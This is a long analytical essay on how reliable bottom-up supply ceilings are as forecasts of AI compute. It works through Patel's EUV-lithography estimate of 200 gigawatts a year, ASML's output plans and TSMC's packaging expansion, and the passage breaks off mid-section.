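# How reliable are bottom-up physical ceilings as forecasts of the limits to AI compute?

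## What a bottom-up ceiling is and how to score one

A bottom-up ceiling is an upper limit on output, calculated by dividing the supply of one scarce input by the amount of that input each unit of output needs. Geologists, engineers and economists have calculated such ceilings for oil, copper, electricity and computer chips. AI forecasters now do the same for AI compute, the computing power that companies use to train and run AI models. They do this because timeline models (quantitative models of when AI will reach a stated level of ability) often take the growth of compute as an input. They ask whether AI compute is capped by the number of machines that print AI chips that the world can build.

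In the interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel asked whether the supply of one kind of machine might set an "absolute gigawatt ceiling" for 2030. Dylan Patel, who runs the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, arrived at roughly 200 gigawatts of new AI chips a year.

These machines work on wafers, thin discs of silicon on which a factory (a "fab") makes many chips at once. The fab builds up the circuits in layers. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, projects a pattern onto the coating from a mask (a step called lithography), and then adds or removes material where the pattern requires. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the think tank IAPS, likens the mask to a custom stencil. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and only the Dutch company ASML makes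 EUV lithography machines in volume. Coarser layers can use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), with wavelengths of 193 nanometres or longer.

A gigawatt of AI compute means the chips and supporting equipment that together draw one gigawatt of electric power. *AI data centers*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts the worldwide draw at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's. Measuring compute in gigawatts understates its growth because newer chips do more work per watt. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in 2024 and again in 2025, while its compute grew about fourfold a year.

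### The general formula

Most ceilings on a rate of output come from one short calculation:

*output per year = installed units × throughput × uptime × share allotted ÷ input needed per unit of output*

Installed units are the machines, wells or power plants in place. Throughput is how much one of them would process in a year without stopping, and uptime is the fraction of the year it runs. The share allotted is the part of a unit's work that goes to the product in question, and the last term is the processing each unit of the product requires. Forecasters often combine throughput, uptime and the last term into a single conversion factor, such as Patel's 3.5 EUV machines per gigawatt.

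Every term in a bottom-up ceiling is an estimate, and the errors multiply. For example, an invented industry has 100 presses, each able to stamp 10,000 plates a year. The presses run 80 percent of the time and spend half of that time on one product, which needs 1,000 plates per unit. The ceiling is 100 × 10,000 × 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000, or 400 units a year. If the true value of every term is more favourable by a factor of 1.2 (120 presses, 12,000 plates, 96 percent uptime, a 60 percent share and 833 plates per unit), the ceiling rises to 995 units, because 1.2 multiplied by itself five times is about 2.5. If every term is less favourable by the same factor, the ceiling falls to 161. An error of a factor of 1.2 in each estimate therefore gives a range whose top is about six times its bottom.

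If the five errors were independent, some would cancel, and the typical combined error would be a factor of about 1.5 (1.2 raised to the square root of five). But they are probably not independent when a product is scarce and valuable, which is when a ceiling matters. Owners then order more machines, run them longer and take capacity away from other customers, while engineers look for ways to use less of the input. These responses all raise output, so a ceiling built from today's values is more likely to be too low than too high, at least where buyers can pay.

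*Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, an earlier bottom-up estimate by Epoch AI, shows how wide an honest range can be. It estimated that data-centre campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts would allow training runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 arithmetic operations. The range is fivefold for power but thirtyfold for the size of the run, in part because a run might last anywhere from two to nine months. For training spread over several sites and for chips, Epoch AI also assumed that one company could get 10 to 40 percent of the supply. Patel's 200 gigawatts assumes 100 percent, which Patel openly says is not the real figure. That assumption is legitimate for a maximum, but it makes the number a poor forecast of what AI companies will actually receive.

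### Physical laws, finite stocks and production rates

Some ceilings follow from a law of physics. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* derives bounds on any computer from the speed of light, Planck's constant and the gravitational constant, which no investment can change. Such limits tend to be far off. Landauer's limit, for example, says that erasing a bit of information at room temperature takes at least 2.85 × 10^-21 joules. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, compares this figure with chips that had up to a billion logic gates and drew as much as 100 watts. At Landauer's limit, a billion gates each erasing a bit a billion times a second would need about three thousandths of a watt. The limit is true, but it is so far below what those chips drew that it is almost useless for forecasting the next ten years.

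Physical limits that are close to what engineers achieve in practice usually depend on engineering assumptions. For example, the optical equation for the finest line a machine can print includes the wavelength of its light, but also the size of the lens and a constant that depends on the chemicals and the process. Forecasters who used the values of their own day got a number that looked like a limit set by physics alone. In *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, Henderson (1994) traced a series of failed predictions to this mistake of treating current performance as an absolute limit.

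Other ceilings come from a finite stock, such as the ore in the ground. The standard calculation estimates how long a known stock will last if its use keeps growing. Bartlett (1978) derives it in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*. If use starts at r₀ a year and grows at a continuous rate k, total use up to time T is (r₀/k)(e^(kT) − 1). Setting that equal to the stock R and solving for T gives an expiry time of (1/k) × ln(kR/r₀ + 1). The model assumes that use grows at a constant rate until the resource runs out, then drops at once to zero.

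*The Limits to Exponential Growth*, a chapter of the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, applied the same formula to metals. Known chromium reserves would last 420 years at constant use, but only 95 years if use grew by 2.6 percent a year. With that growth, five times the reserves would last only 154 years. The corresponding figures for copper were 36, 21 and 48 years. The book warned that prices, mining technology and substitutes would alter these simple calculations, and in its fuller model, chromium lasted 125 years.

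Copper's 48 years ended in 2018, by which time reserves had grown. The US Geological Survey's *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (2026) compares the roughly 280 million tonnes of reserves in 1970 with the 712 million tonnes mined since and the 980 million tonnes of reserves that remained in 2024. The last two figures add up to about six times the first. The Survey describes reserves as a working inventory. Companies explore and prove as much ore as their business needs, and higher prices or better methods turn waste rock into ore. Copper use also grew more slowly than the roughly 4.6 percent a year implied by the book's figures, a rate at which the world would have mined more than twice as much by now. Forecasts of peak oil in the tradition of the geologist M. King Hubbert also start from an estimate of a finite stock, and that estimate may likewise reflect the state of exploration rather than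 how much the earth holds.

Investment can raise the rate at which EUV machines are produced. ASML makes about 70 a year, and Patel expects a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade. Growth is slow partly because the mirrors and light sources come from small groups of specialists who take a long time to train. It is also slow because ASML and its suppliers do not believe demand will be high enough to justify expanding as fast as they could. A ceiling based on a production rate therefore includes a forecast of how much other people will invest, whether or not the forecaster states it.

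### Stocks, flows and lead times

A stock is an amount that exists at one time, and a flow is an amount per year. A compute ceiling is easy to misread if you confuse the two. Patel's 250 to 300 installed EUV machines are a stock, and the 70 new ones added each year are a flow. The whole stock prints chips, so doubling the number of machines made in a year would increase chip output by much less than double. With 280 machines installed and 70 on the way, next year's stock is 350. If ASML somehow delivered 140, the stock would be 420, which is 20 percent more. The 200 gigawatts is also a flow, because it counts only one year's new chips and not those already running.

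Usually only one input, which economists call the binding constraint, limits production at a given time. Until that constraint eases, more of any other input doesn't increase output. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* of March 2026 identifies the bottlenecks in 2025 as high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory. EUV machines and the processor chips they print were not the limit. Even a correct ceiling on EUV output would therefore have given only an upper bound well above the number of AI chips produced that year.

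The standard objection to every ceiling of this kind is substitution, which means getting the same output from a different input or process. In the interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked whether chipmakers short of EUV machines could go back to older processes that print with DUV, just as data-centre builders put gas turbines on site when the electricity grid ran short. The formula has no term for substitution, so a forecaster who wants to allow for it has to add a second line of production with its own machines, yields and costs.

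The firmness of a production ceiling depends largely on lead time, the time between deciding to add capacity and that capacity starting to produce. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that it takes about half a year to buy AI processors in the tens of thousands, one to two years to build a data centre, about two years to upgrade a fab substantially, and four to five years to build an advanced fab from scratch. Delivery of the fab's equipment, much of it from ASML, accounts for 12 to 18 months of the upgrade. For a date closer than the lead time, the machines that will exist are already installed or on order, so calculating the ceiling is little more than counting them. For later dates, the ceiling depends on decisions nobody has made yet. Companies can also shorten lead times under pressure, as the AI company xAI did when it built its Colossus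 data centre in 122 days.

### When demand meets the ceiling

A ceiling has no effect until demand reaches it, so the date matters as well as the height. Let D be the yearly output that buyers want today and C the ceiling today, and suppose that each grows by a constant factor a year, gD for demand and gC for the ceiling. After t years demand is D × gD^t and the ceiling is C × gC^t. They meet when the two are equal, which means that (gD/gC)^t = C/D. Taking logarithms gives

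*t = ln(C/D) ÷ (ln gD − ln gC)*

provided that demand starts below the ceiling and grows faster. The height of the ceiling enters only through its logarithm. For a fast-growing quantity, a large error in the height therefore turns into a small error in the date.

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* of October 2026, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If demand grows at that rate and the ceiling stays fixed, doubling the ceiling delays the date when demand reaches it by ln 2 ÷ ln 2.5, or about 0.76 years (nine months). If the ceiling itself rises 1.3-fold a year, the delay is about 1.06 years. The table gives the delay for several sizes of error, with a commodity growing 2 percent a year for comparison.

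| True ceiling ÷ forecast ceiling | Demand ×2.5 a year, ceiling fixed | Demand ×2.5 a year, ceiling ×1.3 a year | Demand ×1.02 a year, ceiling fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.44 years | 0.62 years | 20 years |
| 2 | 0.76 years | 1.06 years | 35 years |
| 5 | 1.8 years | 2.5 years | 81 years |
| 10 | 2.5 years | 3.5 years | 116 years |

A forecast of AI compute can therefore be far off on the level but only slightly off on the date. For a slow-growing commodity, the same error in the level makes the date wrong by a generation or more.

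The growth rates are less certain than the height of the ceiling. If demand is a tenth of a fixed ceiling, it reaches the ceiling in 2.5 years when it grows 2.5-fold a year and in 5.7 years when it grows 1.5-fold a year. The 2.5-fold rate comes from Epoch AI's count of chips sold, which may understate growth in demand because demand still exceeds supply.

The 2.5 is growth in computing, but the EUV ceiling is in gigawatts, so the two can't be compared directly. In OpenAI's figures, power tripled while computing quadrupled, which suggests that computing per gigawatt grows about 1.3-fold a year. If that holds more widely, a ceiling fixed in gigawatts rises about 1.3-fold a year in computing terms, and the middle column of the table applies.

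The logarithm reduces the effect of a ceiling error on the date when demand meets the ceiling, but not on the compute produced afterwards. Output then follows the ceiling, so a forecaster who set it at half its true height will underestimate new compute by half in every later year. How much this matters depends on whether a timeline model has AI reaching the stated level of ability before or after demand meets the ceiling.

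### Scoring the forecasts

Five questions allow a comparison between ceilings as different as copper reserves and chip factories:

1. Did output exceed the number?
2. When did it do so, counted from the forecast and set against any date the forecaster gave?
3. By what route?
4. At what cost?
5. Did the quantity people cared about keep growing?

Output may have stayed under the ceiling because the constraint was real or because demand never came near it, and in the second case the forecast has not been tested. Where output did exceed the ceiling, the cause can usually be traced to one of the terms in the formula: more machines, faster machines, a larger share or a smaller need per unit. Substitution is the exception, because it lies outside the formula. Cost also matters. If a producer beats the ceiling at ten times the old price, the number was wrong, but most buyers can still get only about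 as much as the forecaster predicted.

The fifth question is needed because forecasts often use a proxy for the quantity people care about. Chip-industry roadmaps once projected processors running at 10 gigahertz, but Markov records that the processors of that generation ran at 3 to 4. Heat had stopped clock speeds from rising, but manufacturers kept selling faster computers by putting several processor cores on each chip. Compute capacity is a similarly imperfect proxy for how much useful work AI chips can do. In the year that Epoch AI measured, compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, while the capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on how well the chips suit that work, grew 4.6-fold.

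## EUV machines and the 200-gigawatt ceiling

Patel's estimate starts from one gigawatt of data centre filled with Rubin chips, the generation Nvidia planned to release in late 2026. Patel calculates how many wafers those chips require, then how many EUV exposures the wafers require, and then how many EUV machines it takes to make those exposures. A reader can check each step with a calculator.

### From wafers to machines

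A gigawatt of Rubin takes about 55,000 wafers from the 3 nm process, 6,000 from the older 5 nm process, and 170,000 wafers of DRAM, the working memory that manufacturers stack to make high-bandwidth memory. (The process names label manufacturing generations and don't measure any part of the chip.) According to Patel, a 3 nm wafer goes through about 70 lithography steps, and 20 of them use EUV. Each EUV step exposes the whole wafer and is called a pass, so the 3 nm wafers need 55,000 × 20, or 1.1 million, EUV passes.

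Patel puts the total at roughly 2 million passes and doesn't split the other 900,000 between the 5 nm wafers and the memory, but the possible range for memory is narrow. If the 5 nm wafers needed as many as 20 passes each, they would account for 120,000, which leaves 780,000 for memory, or 4.6 per memory wafer. If the 5 nm wafers needed none, memory would get 5.3 per wafer. So memory wafers need about five EUV passes each and account for around two fifths of all the EUV work behind an AI data centre.

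Patel then assumes that one machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time. A year has 8,760 hours, so:

*75 × 8,760 × 0.9 ≈ 591,000 passes per machine per year*

*2,000,000 ÷ 591,000 ≈ 3.4 machines per gigawatt*

Patel rounds this up to 3.5. The full unit is machines per gigawatt *per year*, because the same 3.5 machines can expose the wafers for another gigawatt the next year.

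EUV machines cost little compared with the data centres that depend on them. At $300 million to $400 million each, the 3.5 machines needed to supply a gigawatt of chips a year cost about $1.2 billion, while Patel puts the cost of a gigawatt of data centre at roughly $50 billion. Fabs also keep an EUV machine for ten years or so, so the same machines can supply about ten gigawatts, which brings their share to about a quarter of one percent of the cost. Doubling their price would barely change the total, so if EUV machines limit AI chips, it is because they take a long time to build, not because of their price.

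### From machines to gigawatts a year

Patel starts with the 250 to 300 EUV machines that fabs already had in March 2026 and adds 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a rising number each year after that, up to 100 in 2030. Assuming 90 in 2028 and 95 in 2029 gives 435 new machines and a total of 685 to 735, which matches Patel's 700. Dividing 700 by 3.5 gives 200 gigawatts of new chips a year, or 207 without the rounding.

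The 200 gigawatts is the annual rate that the stock of EUV machines would reach at the end of 2030, so it is really a figure for 2031. The machines that ASML ships during 2030 can't contribute a full year's work. ASML assembles each one in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and reassembles it there, which takes many months. Output from only the roughly 610 machines in place when 2030 begins would be 174 gigawatts that year.

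Patel expects the United States to add about 20 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2026. At 3.5 EUV machines per gigawatt, making the chips would occupy about 70 machines, or a quarter of the stock. EUV would therefore not yet be the limit, just as Epoch AI found for 2025. Patel expects it to become the binding constraint in 2028 or 2029.

That expectation rests on how much compute the AI companies say they want. Sam Altman of OpenAI has talked of adding a gigawatt a week by 2030, or 52 a year. Patel thinks Anthropic and Google each need about as much, and Elon Musk wants to put 100 gigawatts a year into space. Together these come to 256 gigawatts a year, more than the ceiling. But these figures are ambitions, and most of the money for them doesn't exist yet.

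### Why 75 wafers an hour is so low

Throughput is the weakest factor in the calculation. In an April interview on its quarterly results, ASML (2026) said its current model, the NXE:3800E, processes 230 wafers an hour, up from 220. The new speed is three times Patel's figure. At that speed, a gigawatt would need only 1.1 machines, and 700 machines could support 635 gigawatts a year.

Patel doesn't break the 75 down, but there are good reasons for a fab's yearly average to fall far below the rated speed. One is the dose, the amount of light energy that each square centimetre of the wafer's coating receives. Manufacturers rate their machines at a standard dose, but very fine features often need a higher one, because too few photons on a small area leave ragged edges. A higher dose requires a longer exposure, which slows the machine.

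At 230 wafers an hour, each wafer takes 15.7 seconds. If the light is on for roughly 10 of those seconds and the machine spends the rest moving and swapping wafers, doubling the dose stretches the total to about 25.7 seconds, or 140 wafers an hour, and tripling it gives about 101. A higher dose alone would cut the rate to 75 only if it were more than four times the standard. That seems too much for an average over all layers, some of which need far less light than others.

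So other causes probably contribute. The stock includes machines from the early years of EUV, and Patel says the machines' capabilities, especially throughput, have more than doubled since then. A machine that is ready to run may also sit idle because the previous step is late, or spend time on test wafers and on repeating failed exposures. The 90 percent uptime figure doesn't account for any of that. For illustration, losing 40 percent to dose, then 20 percent to older machines, then 30 percent to idling and repeats would reduce 230 to 77.

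The figure of 75 may well be a fair average for the machines in use now, but it is a poor assumption for 2030 because most of these losses can shrink. Patel says the estimate ignores throughput gains for simplicity, and ASML already has such gains on its schedule. The next model, the NXE:3800F, is rated at 260 wafers an hour. Earnings Whispers' *ASML Holding N.V. Q3 F2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) reports that ASML plans to introduce it in small numbers in 2027, with the larger effect from 2028. ASML has also demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source, which it expects to raise the speed to 330 wafers an hour in 2031. A stronger source delivers the same dose in less time, so it helps most on the layers that slow the machines down today.

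If real throughput rises in the same proportion as the ratings, Patel's figure of 75 becomes 85 with the 3800F and 108 with the 2031 machine. The average across all installed machines will lag because old ones remain in use, though ASML sells upgrades for them.

### The other factors

The number of passes per gigawatt could rise or fall. Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of ASML's July call with investors, records that memory makers are using more EUV layers with each new generation, partly because one EUV exposure costs less than the several DUV exposures it replaces. If memory wafers needed seven passes instead of five, the total would rise to about 2.4 million passes per gigawatt.

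A different kind of EUV machine could bring the number down. Its optics have a larger numerical aperture (NA), so they focus a wider cone of light onto the wafer and print finer lines. ASML calls these machines High NA and the ordinary ones low NA. Chipmakers have reported that High NA lets them print with one mask what now takes three. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced that Intel already uses High NA in volume production for certain layers of a laptop processor. Samsung plans to follow in 2028 and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which makes most AI processors, around 2030. Only four or five High NA machines are due to ship in 2026, so the extra memory layers will probably matter more than the saved masks until the end of the decade.

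EUV machines limit the number of wafers, so the ceiling in gigawatts also depends on how much power each wafer's chips use. One gigawatt spread over 55,000 wafers is about 18 kilowatts for each 3 nm wafer, including the memory, cooling and everything else in the building. Future chips that draw more power per wafer would raise the ceiling without any more EUV machines, while chips that do the same work on less power would lower it without reducing the amount of computing. The conversion from wafers to gigawatts holds only for chips that draw about as much power per wafer as Rubin.

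The table changes one factor at a time and leaves the others at Patel's values, with 700 machines and all of their time given to AI.

| Assumption changed | Machines per gigawatt | Gigawatts a year |
|---|---|---|
| None (Patel's factors, unrounded) | 3.4 | 207 |
| 85 wafers an hour | 3.0 | 235 |
| 108 wafers an hour | 2.3 | 298 |
| 230 wafers an hour (rated speed) | 1.1 | 635 |
| 80 percent uptime | 3.8 | 184 |
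| 2.4 million passes per gigawatt | 4.1 | 172 |
| 610 machines | 3.4 | 180 |
| Half of machine time for AI | 3.4 | 103 |

Uptime hardly matters, because 90 percent is already close to the maximum. The share for AI matters a great deal, but it depends on competition between buyers, not on the machines. Throughput is therefore the factor that could make the ceiling itself badly wrong. The rated speed of 230 wafers an hour is the upper limit. No fab will average that on high-dose layers, but one that got halfway there would double Patel's number.

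### Why ASML cannot simply build more

Dwarkesh Patel asked in the interview what would happen if ASML doubled or tripled its investment. Dylan Patel answered by going through the machine's four main parts.

The light source comes from Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego. It drops tiny beads of molten tin and hits each one three times with a laser. The first two hits shape the bead, and the third makes it emit EUV light. The optics come mainly from Carl Zeiss in Germany. Each machine has about 18 mirrors, coated with many extremely thin layers, and a small flaw in the coating or curvature spoils the mirror. Sixty machines a year need about 1,100 mirrors, which is far too few for mass production and, in Patel's words, "quite artisanal". Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss work on EUV. Two stages carry the mask and the wafer. They accelerate in opposite directions at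 about nine times the acceleration of gravity, and must still align successive layers of the chip to within about 3 nanometres.

Patel's other reason is that suppliers doubt the demand. Patel says the AI companies know how much compute they need, but Nvidia plans for a little less, and each supplier further down the chain plans for less again, in some cases for half. The workshops that make the mirrors are therefore late to accept that they must expand, and the expansion then takes years.

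In 2025, for example, ASML expected weak demand for its immersion machines (the most advanced DUV type) and told Zeiss to prepare for far fewer of them in 2026. Demand then recovered, and ASML started 2026 short of optics. It expected to catch up in the second half and ship about 130 machines over the year, as many as in 2025. The wrong forecast thus reduced shipments for about half a year, even though both companies had been making the product for a long time.

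### What ASML has done since March

Patel's date is still four years away, but part of the forecast can already be checked. ASML shipped 48 EUV machines in 2025, according to Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. In April 2026, ASML expected to make at least 60 low-NA machines that year and at least 80 in 2027. In July, ASML (2026) raised the 2026 figure to about 65, planned 30 percent more for 2027 and said it was investigating another 30 percent for 2028. That would come to about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028.

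These figures are close to Patel's forecast for the first two years. The 65 low-NA machines and four or five High NA machines for 2026 total about 70, which matches Patel's number, and the 85 for 2027 is slightly above Patel's 80. But in 2028, ASML may reach the output that Patel expected only at the end of the decade.

In July, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told investors that the company could make both 30 percent increases in its existing clean rooms. TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports that building and testing a machine used to take about 22 weeks, and that ASML wants to cut this to 15 or 16, partly by doing fewer tests. It is also moving research machines out of the clean rooms to make space for production. If clean-room space limits output, cutting the time from 22 weeks to 16 would let the same space produce 38 percent more machines a year, and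 cutting it to 15 would allow 47 percent more. Either would cover the 2027 increase, but the two increases compound to 69 percent, so the 2028 increase also depends on the freed space and on suppliers keeping up.

The wafer capacity ASML ships will grow faster than the number of machines. On the July call, its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that 30 percent more machines in 2027 would bring approximately 45 percent more wafer capacity, which implies that the average new machine will be about 12 percent faster (1.45 ÷ 1.30). An older, slower model still makes up part of the 2026 shipments, but ASML is running out of it, and nearly all its customers will get the 3800E in 2027.

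The 45 percent is the year-over-year growth in shipments. The number of installed machines will grow by much less. With about 340 in place at the end of 2026, another 85 add 25 percent. Wafer capacity will grow by somewhat more than that because the new machines are faster.

Upgrades are quicker because they improve machines already installed. ASML's sales of service and upgrades rose from €2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to €3.3 billion in the third, and Dassen expected €3.7 billion in the fourth, driven largely by upgrades. The packages cover every version of the low-NA machine. Chipmakers like them because they add capacity to an existing fab without the years-long wait for a new one. But Nordqvist (2026) points out in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* that the rest of the factory has to keep pace, or the faster machine will sit idle for lack of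 wafers.

In October, Fouquet said that the supply ASML had planned in July for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, and that the company was looking for ways to add more, especially from 2028 (Xinhua, *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028*, 2026). Some customers already wanted to order for 2029 and 2030. ASML had begun building a second large campus in Eindhoven on 8 September. The October quarterly results are its most recent, and it has promised a new long-term forecast for June 2027.

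Nordqvist rightly cautions that interest in an order is not yet a sale, and customers can still change their forecasts before delivery. But the tone changed remarkably quickly. In July, Dassen called 85 machines a fair balance between what customers wanted and what the supply chain could do, and three months later demand had exceeded that level.

This confirms Patel's account that output had been growing slowly largely because of doubt about demand. Once customers committed, ASML found room in its existing buildings for two 30 percent increases in output. These easy gains will soon run out, because shorter tests and tidier clean rooms can't provide a third and fourth increase. Nobody outside the companies knows how fast Zeiss can add mirrors, and Patel's argument about specialists and optics remains untested for 2029 and 2030.

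Higher output at ASML would raise the ceiling less than the headlines suggest. If ASML makes 65, 85 and 110 machines in the next three years and then stays at 110, the stock at the end of 2030 will be about 755, against 710 on Patel's path. If output keeps growing by 30 percent a year, to 143 in 2029 and 186 in 2030, the stock will be about 864, 22 percent above Patel's path. To reach 1,420, double Patel's figure, ASML would have to make over 440 machines in both 2029 and 2030, four times the output it is now studying for 2028. Patel's machine count therefore looks reliable to within perhaps 25 percent.

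The ceiling is sensitive to Patel's throughput figure. With 755 machines, it is 253 gigawatts a year at 85 wafers an hour and 321 at 108. If memory wafers then need seven passes each, these figures drop to 211 and 268. Most plausible combinations give more than 200 gigawatts, and a ceiling of 200 to 320 fits the evidence of late 2026 better than a single number. That range leaves out older fabs that print without EUV.

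### The Europe 2031 total

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, uses Patel's numbers and assumes about 700 EUV machines by 2031. It concludes that these could in theory produce 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI compute "from 2026 onwards". This must be a total over several years, since 700 machines produce only 200 gigawatts a year.

The table does this with a starting stock of 275 machines, the middle of Patel's range, and the yearly additions used above. It counts only the machines in place at the start of each year.

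| Year | Machines at start of year | Added during the year | Gigawatts of new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 275 | 70 | 79 |
| 2027 | 345 | 80 | 99 |
| 2028 | 425 | 90 | 121 |
| 2029 | 515 | 95 | 147 |
| 2030 | 610 | 100 | 174 |
| 2031 | 710 | not counted | 203 |
| Total | | | 823 |

The total is 780 gigawatts if the calculation starts from 250 machines instead of 275, and 866 if it starts from 300. The Europe 2031 range is therefore correct on Patel's assumptions, but only if production is counted over six full years, through the end of 2031. Production over the five years through the end of 2030 comes to only 620 gigawatts.

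Europe 2031 then supposes that AI gets half of the EUV capacity, which would allow 390 to 430 gigawatts of new chips, and notes that its own forecast of 373 gigawatts by 2031 is below that limit. The forecast includes the roughly 30 gigawatts already running at the beginning of 2026, so if few old chips retire, new chips have to supply only about 343 gigawatts, which leaves more room than the comparison suggests. But AI does not have half of the capacity today. If its share rose evenly from 25 percent in 2026 to 50 percent in 2031, new production would come to 330 gigawatts and the total to 360, slightly below the forecast.

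The reason Europe 2031 gives for slower growth is more of a problem. It projects that the world's AI compute will grow only 1.25-fold a year by 2031, down from about 2.2-fold now, and attributes the slowdown mainly to EUV lithography. Growth of 1.25-fold to a total of 373 gigawatts means about 75 gigawatts of new chips in 2031. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, making them would occupy about 260 of the 710 machines. For EUV to limit AI growth then, makers of chips for phones, PCs and other non-AI uses would have to keep more than 60 percent of the machines while competing with AI buyers for whom the machines' cost is negligible.

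## Chip packaging and memory for AI, 2023 to 2026

Patel expects EUV machines to limit AI chip production only from 2028 or 2029. Packaging and memory have already run short, and enough time has passed to compare early forecasts for both with actual production.

### One chip, three inputs

An AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 combines three products. Logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, come from the most advanced wafers. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) feeds them data. SemiAnalysis' *AI Capacity Constraints* describes a typical HBM stack as eight layers of DRAM on top of a controller die, with wires running vertically through the silicon. The third product is packaging, and TSMC's process, CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate), mounts the dies and memory stacks together on a base with very fine wiring. If this step fails, the manufacturer can lose both the die and the memory.

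Every chip needs all three, so the scarcest one is the binding constraint:

*chips = the smallest of (logic supply ÷ logic per chip), (HBM supply ÷ HBM per chip) and (packaging supply ÷ packaging per chip)*

Suppose there are enough logic dies for 8 million chips, enough HBM for 1.2 million and enough packaging for 1 million. Packaging then limits output to 1 million chips. Doubling the number of logic dies would not raise output, and 50% more packaging would add only 200,000 chips, because HBM would then run out.

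### How TSMC expanded packaging

TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch AI collected estimates from the trade press. They put it at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. These are packaging wafers, so the numbers can't be compared with counts of logic wafers. Based on the midpoint of each range, capacity grew 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025, or nearly fivefold in two years.

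A forecaster who treated the capacity of late 2023 as fixed would have set a ceiling of about 174,000 packaging wafers a year. Epoch AI estimates that 580,000 to 625,000 wafers were available for chips produced in 2025, around three and a half times as many.

The expansion was quick partly because packaging is much simpler than making chips. Patel says a fab takes two to three years to build, whereas TSMC could put packaging lines into an existing building. Chen and Shen reported in August 2024 that TSMC had just bought a display-panel factory for this purpose (*TSMC to see CoWoS production capacity reach 60,000 wafers in 2025*). TrendForce expected small-scale production there by the end of 2025, about 16 months after the purchase (*TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan*, 2024). TSMC was also building at two other sites in Taiwan.

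TSMC also ordered early, and had already placed its equipment orders for 2026 by October 2024, according to TechPowerUp. According to Patel, Nvidia signed orders for 3 nm wafers that it could not cancel, and may have paid deposits, well before Google or Amazon did. Nvidia can't use those wafers without packaging, so these commitments presumably made it safer for TSMC to expand both wafer and packaging capacity.

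Buyers don't seem to have paid much extra for the new capacity. TechPowerUp put TSMC's gross margin on advanced packaging slightly below the company's average, which would be unlikely if TSMC were charging scarcity prices.

Even after this expansion, demand still exceeded supply in mid-2026, by around 20 percent according to a report that TrendForce (2026) relayed in June, and investors expected the gap to shrink to about 10 percent by the end of the year. Packaging therefore limited the supply of AI chips for roughly three years while packaging capacity multiplied. A forecast made in 2023 could have identified this bottleneck correctly and still been far too low if it assumed that output would stay near its 2023 level.

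### What forecasters expected

Few forecasters in 2023 and 2024 made that mistake, because TSMC had announced that it would expand. *TSMC to Expand CoWoS Capacity by 60% Yearly Through 2026* (Shilov, 2024) reports that the company planned in 2023 to more than double capacity by the end of 2024, and later planned to add 60 percent a year through 2026. The later plan comes to about 59,000 wafers a month if the growth starts from the end of 2023. As late as June 2025, DIGITIMES expected TSMC's growth to slow to 26 percent in 2026.

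The table compares these and other forecasts with later estimates. For the end of 2026, Epoch AI uses 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month, while TrendForce reports 120,000 to 140,000, so the last column spans both ranges.

| Forecast | For the end of | Wafers a month | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, 2023 | 2024 | More than double 2023 | About 2.6 times 2023 |
| TSMC, May 2024 | 2026 | About 59,000 | 90,000–140,000 |
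| Epoch AI, August 2024 | 2024 | 33,000–35,000 | 35,000–40,000 |
| Chen and Shen, August 2024 | 2025 | 60,000 | 65,000–75,000 |
| Chen and Shen, August 2024 | 2026 | 70,000–80,000 | 90,000–140,000 |
| TechPowerUp, October 2024 | 2025 | 80,000 | 65,000–75,000 |
| TrendForce, December 2024 | 2026 | 90,000 | 90,000–140,000 |
| DIGITIMES, June 2025 | 2026 | 88,000 | 90,000–140,000 |

Only the October 2024 forecast was too high. Forecasts looking a year or so ahead were off by perhaps 20 percent, while TSMC's plan for 2026 now looks too low by a third to more than a half. If capacity rose evenly through 2025, TSMC passed the planned 59,000 wafers a month around the end of August 2025, about 16 months early. The later estimates come from the same kind of trade reporting as the forecasts, so small differences between them mean little.

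### Why logic dies were slack in 2025

While packaging was in short supply, AI designers used only a small share of the world's advanced logic. Epoch AI estimated how many chips the four largest designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) produced in 2025, calculated how much logic, HBM and packaging those chips used, and divided each amount by the world supply.

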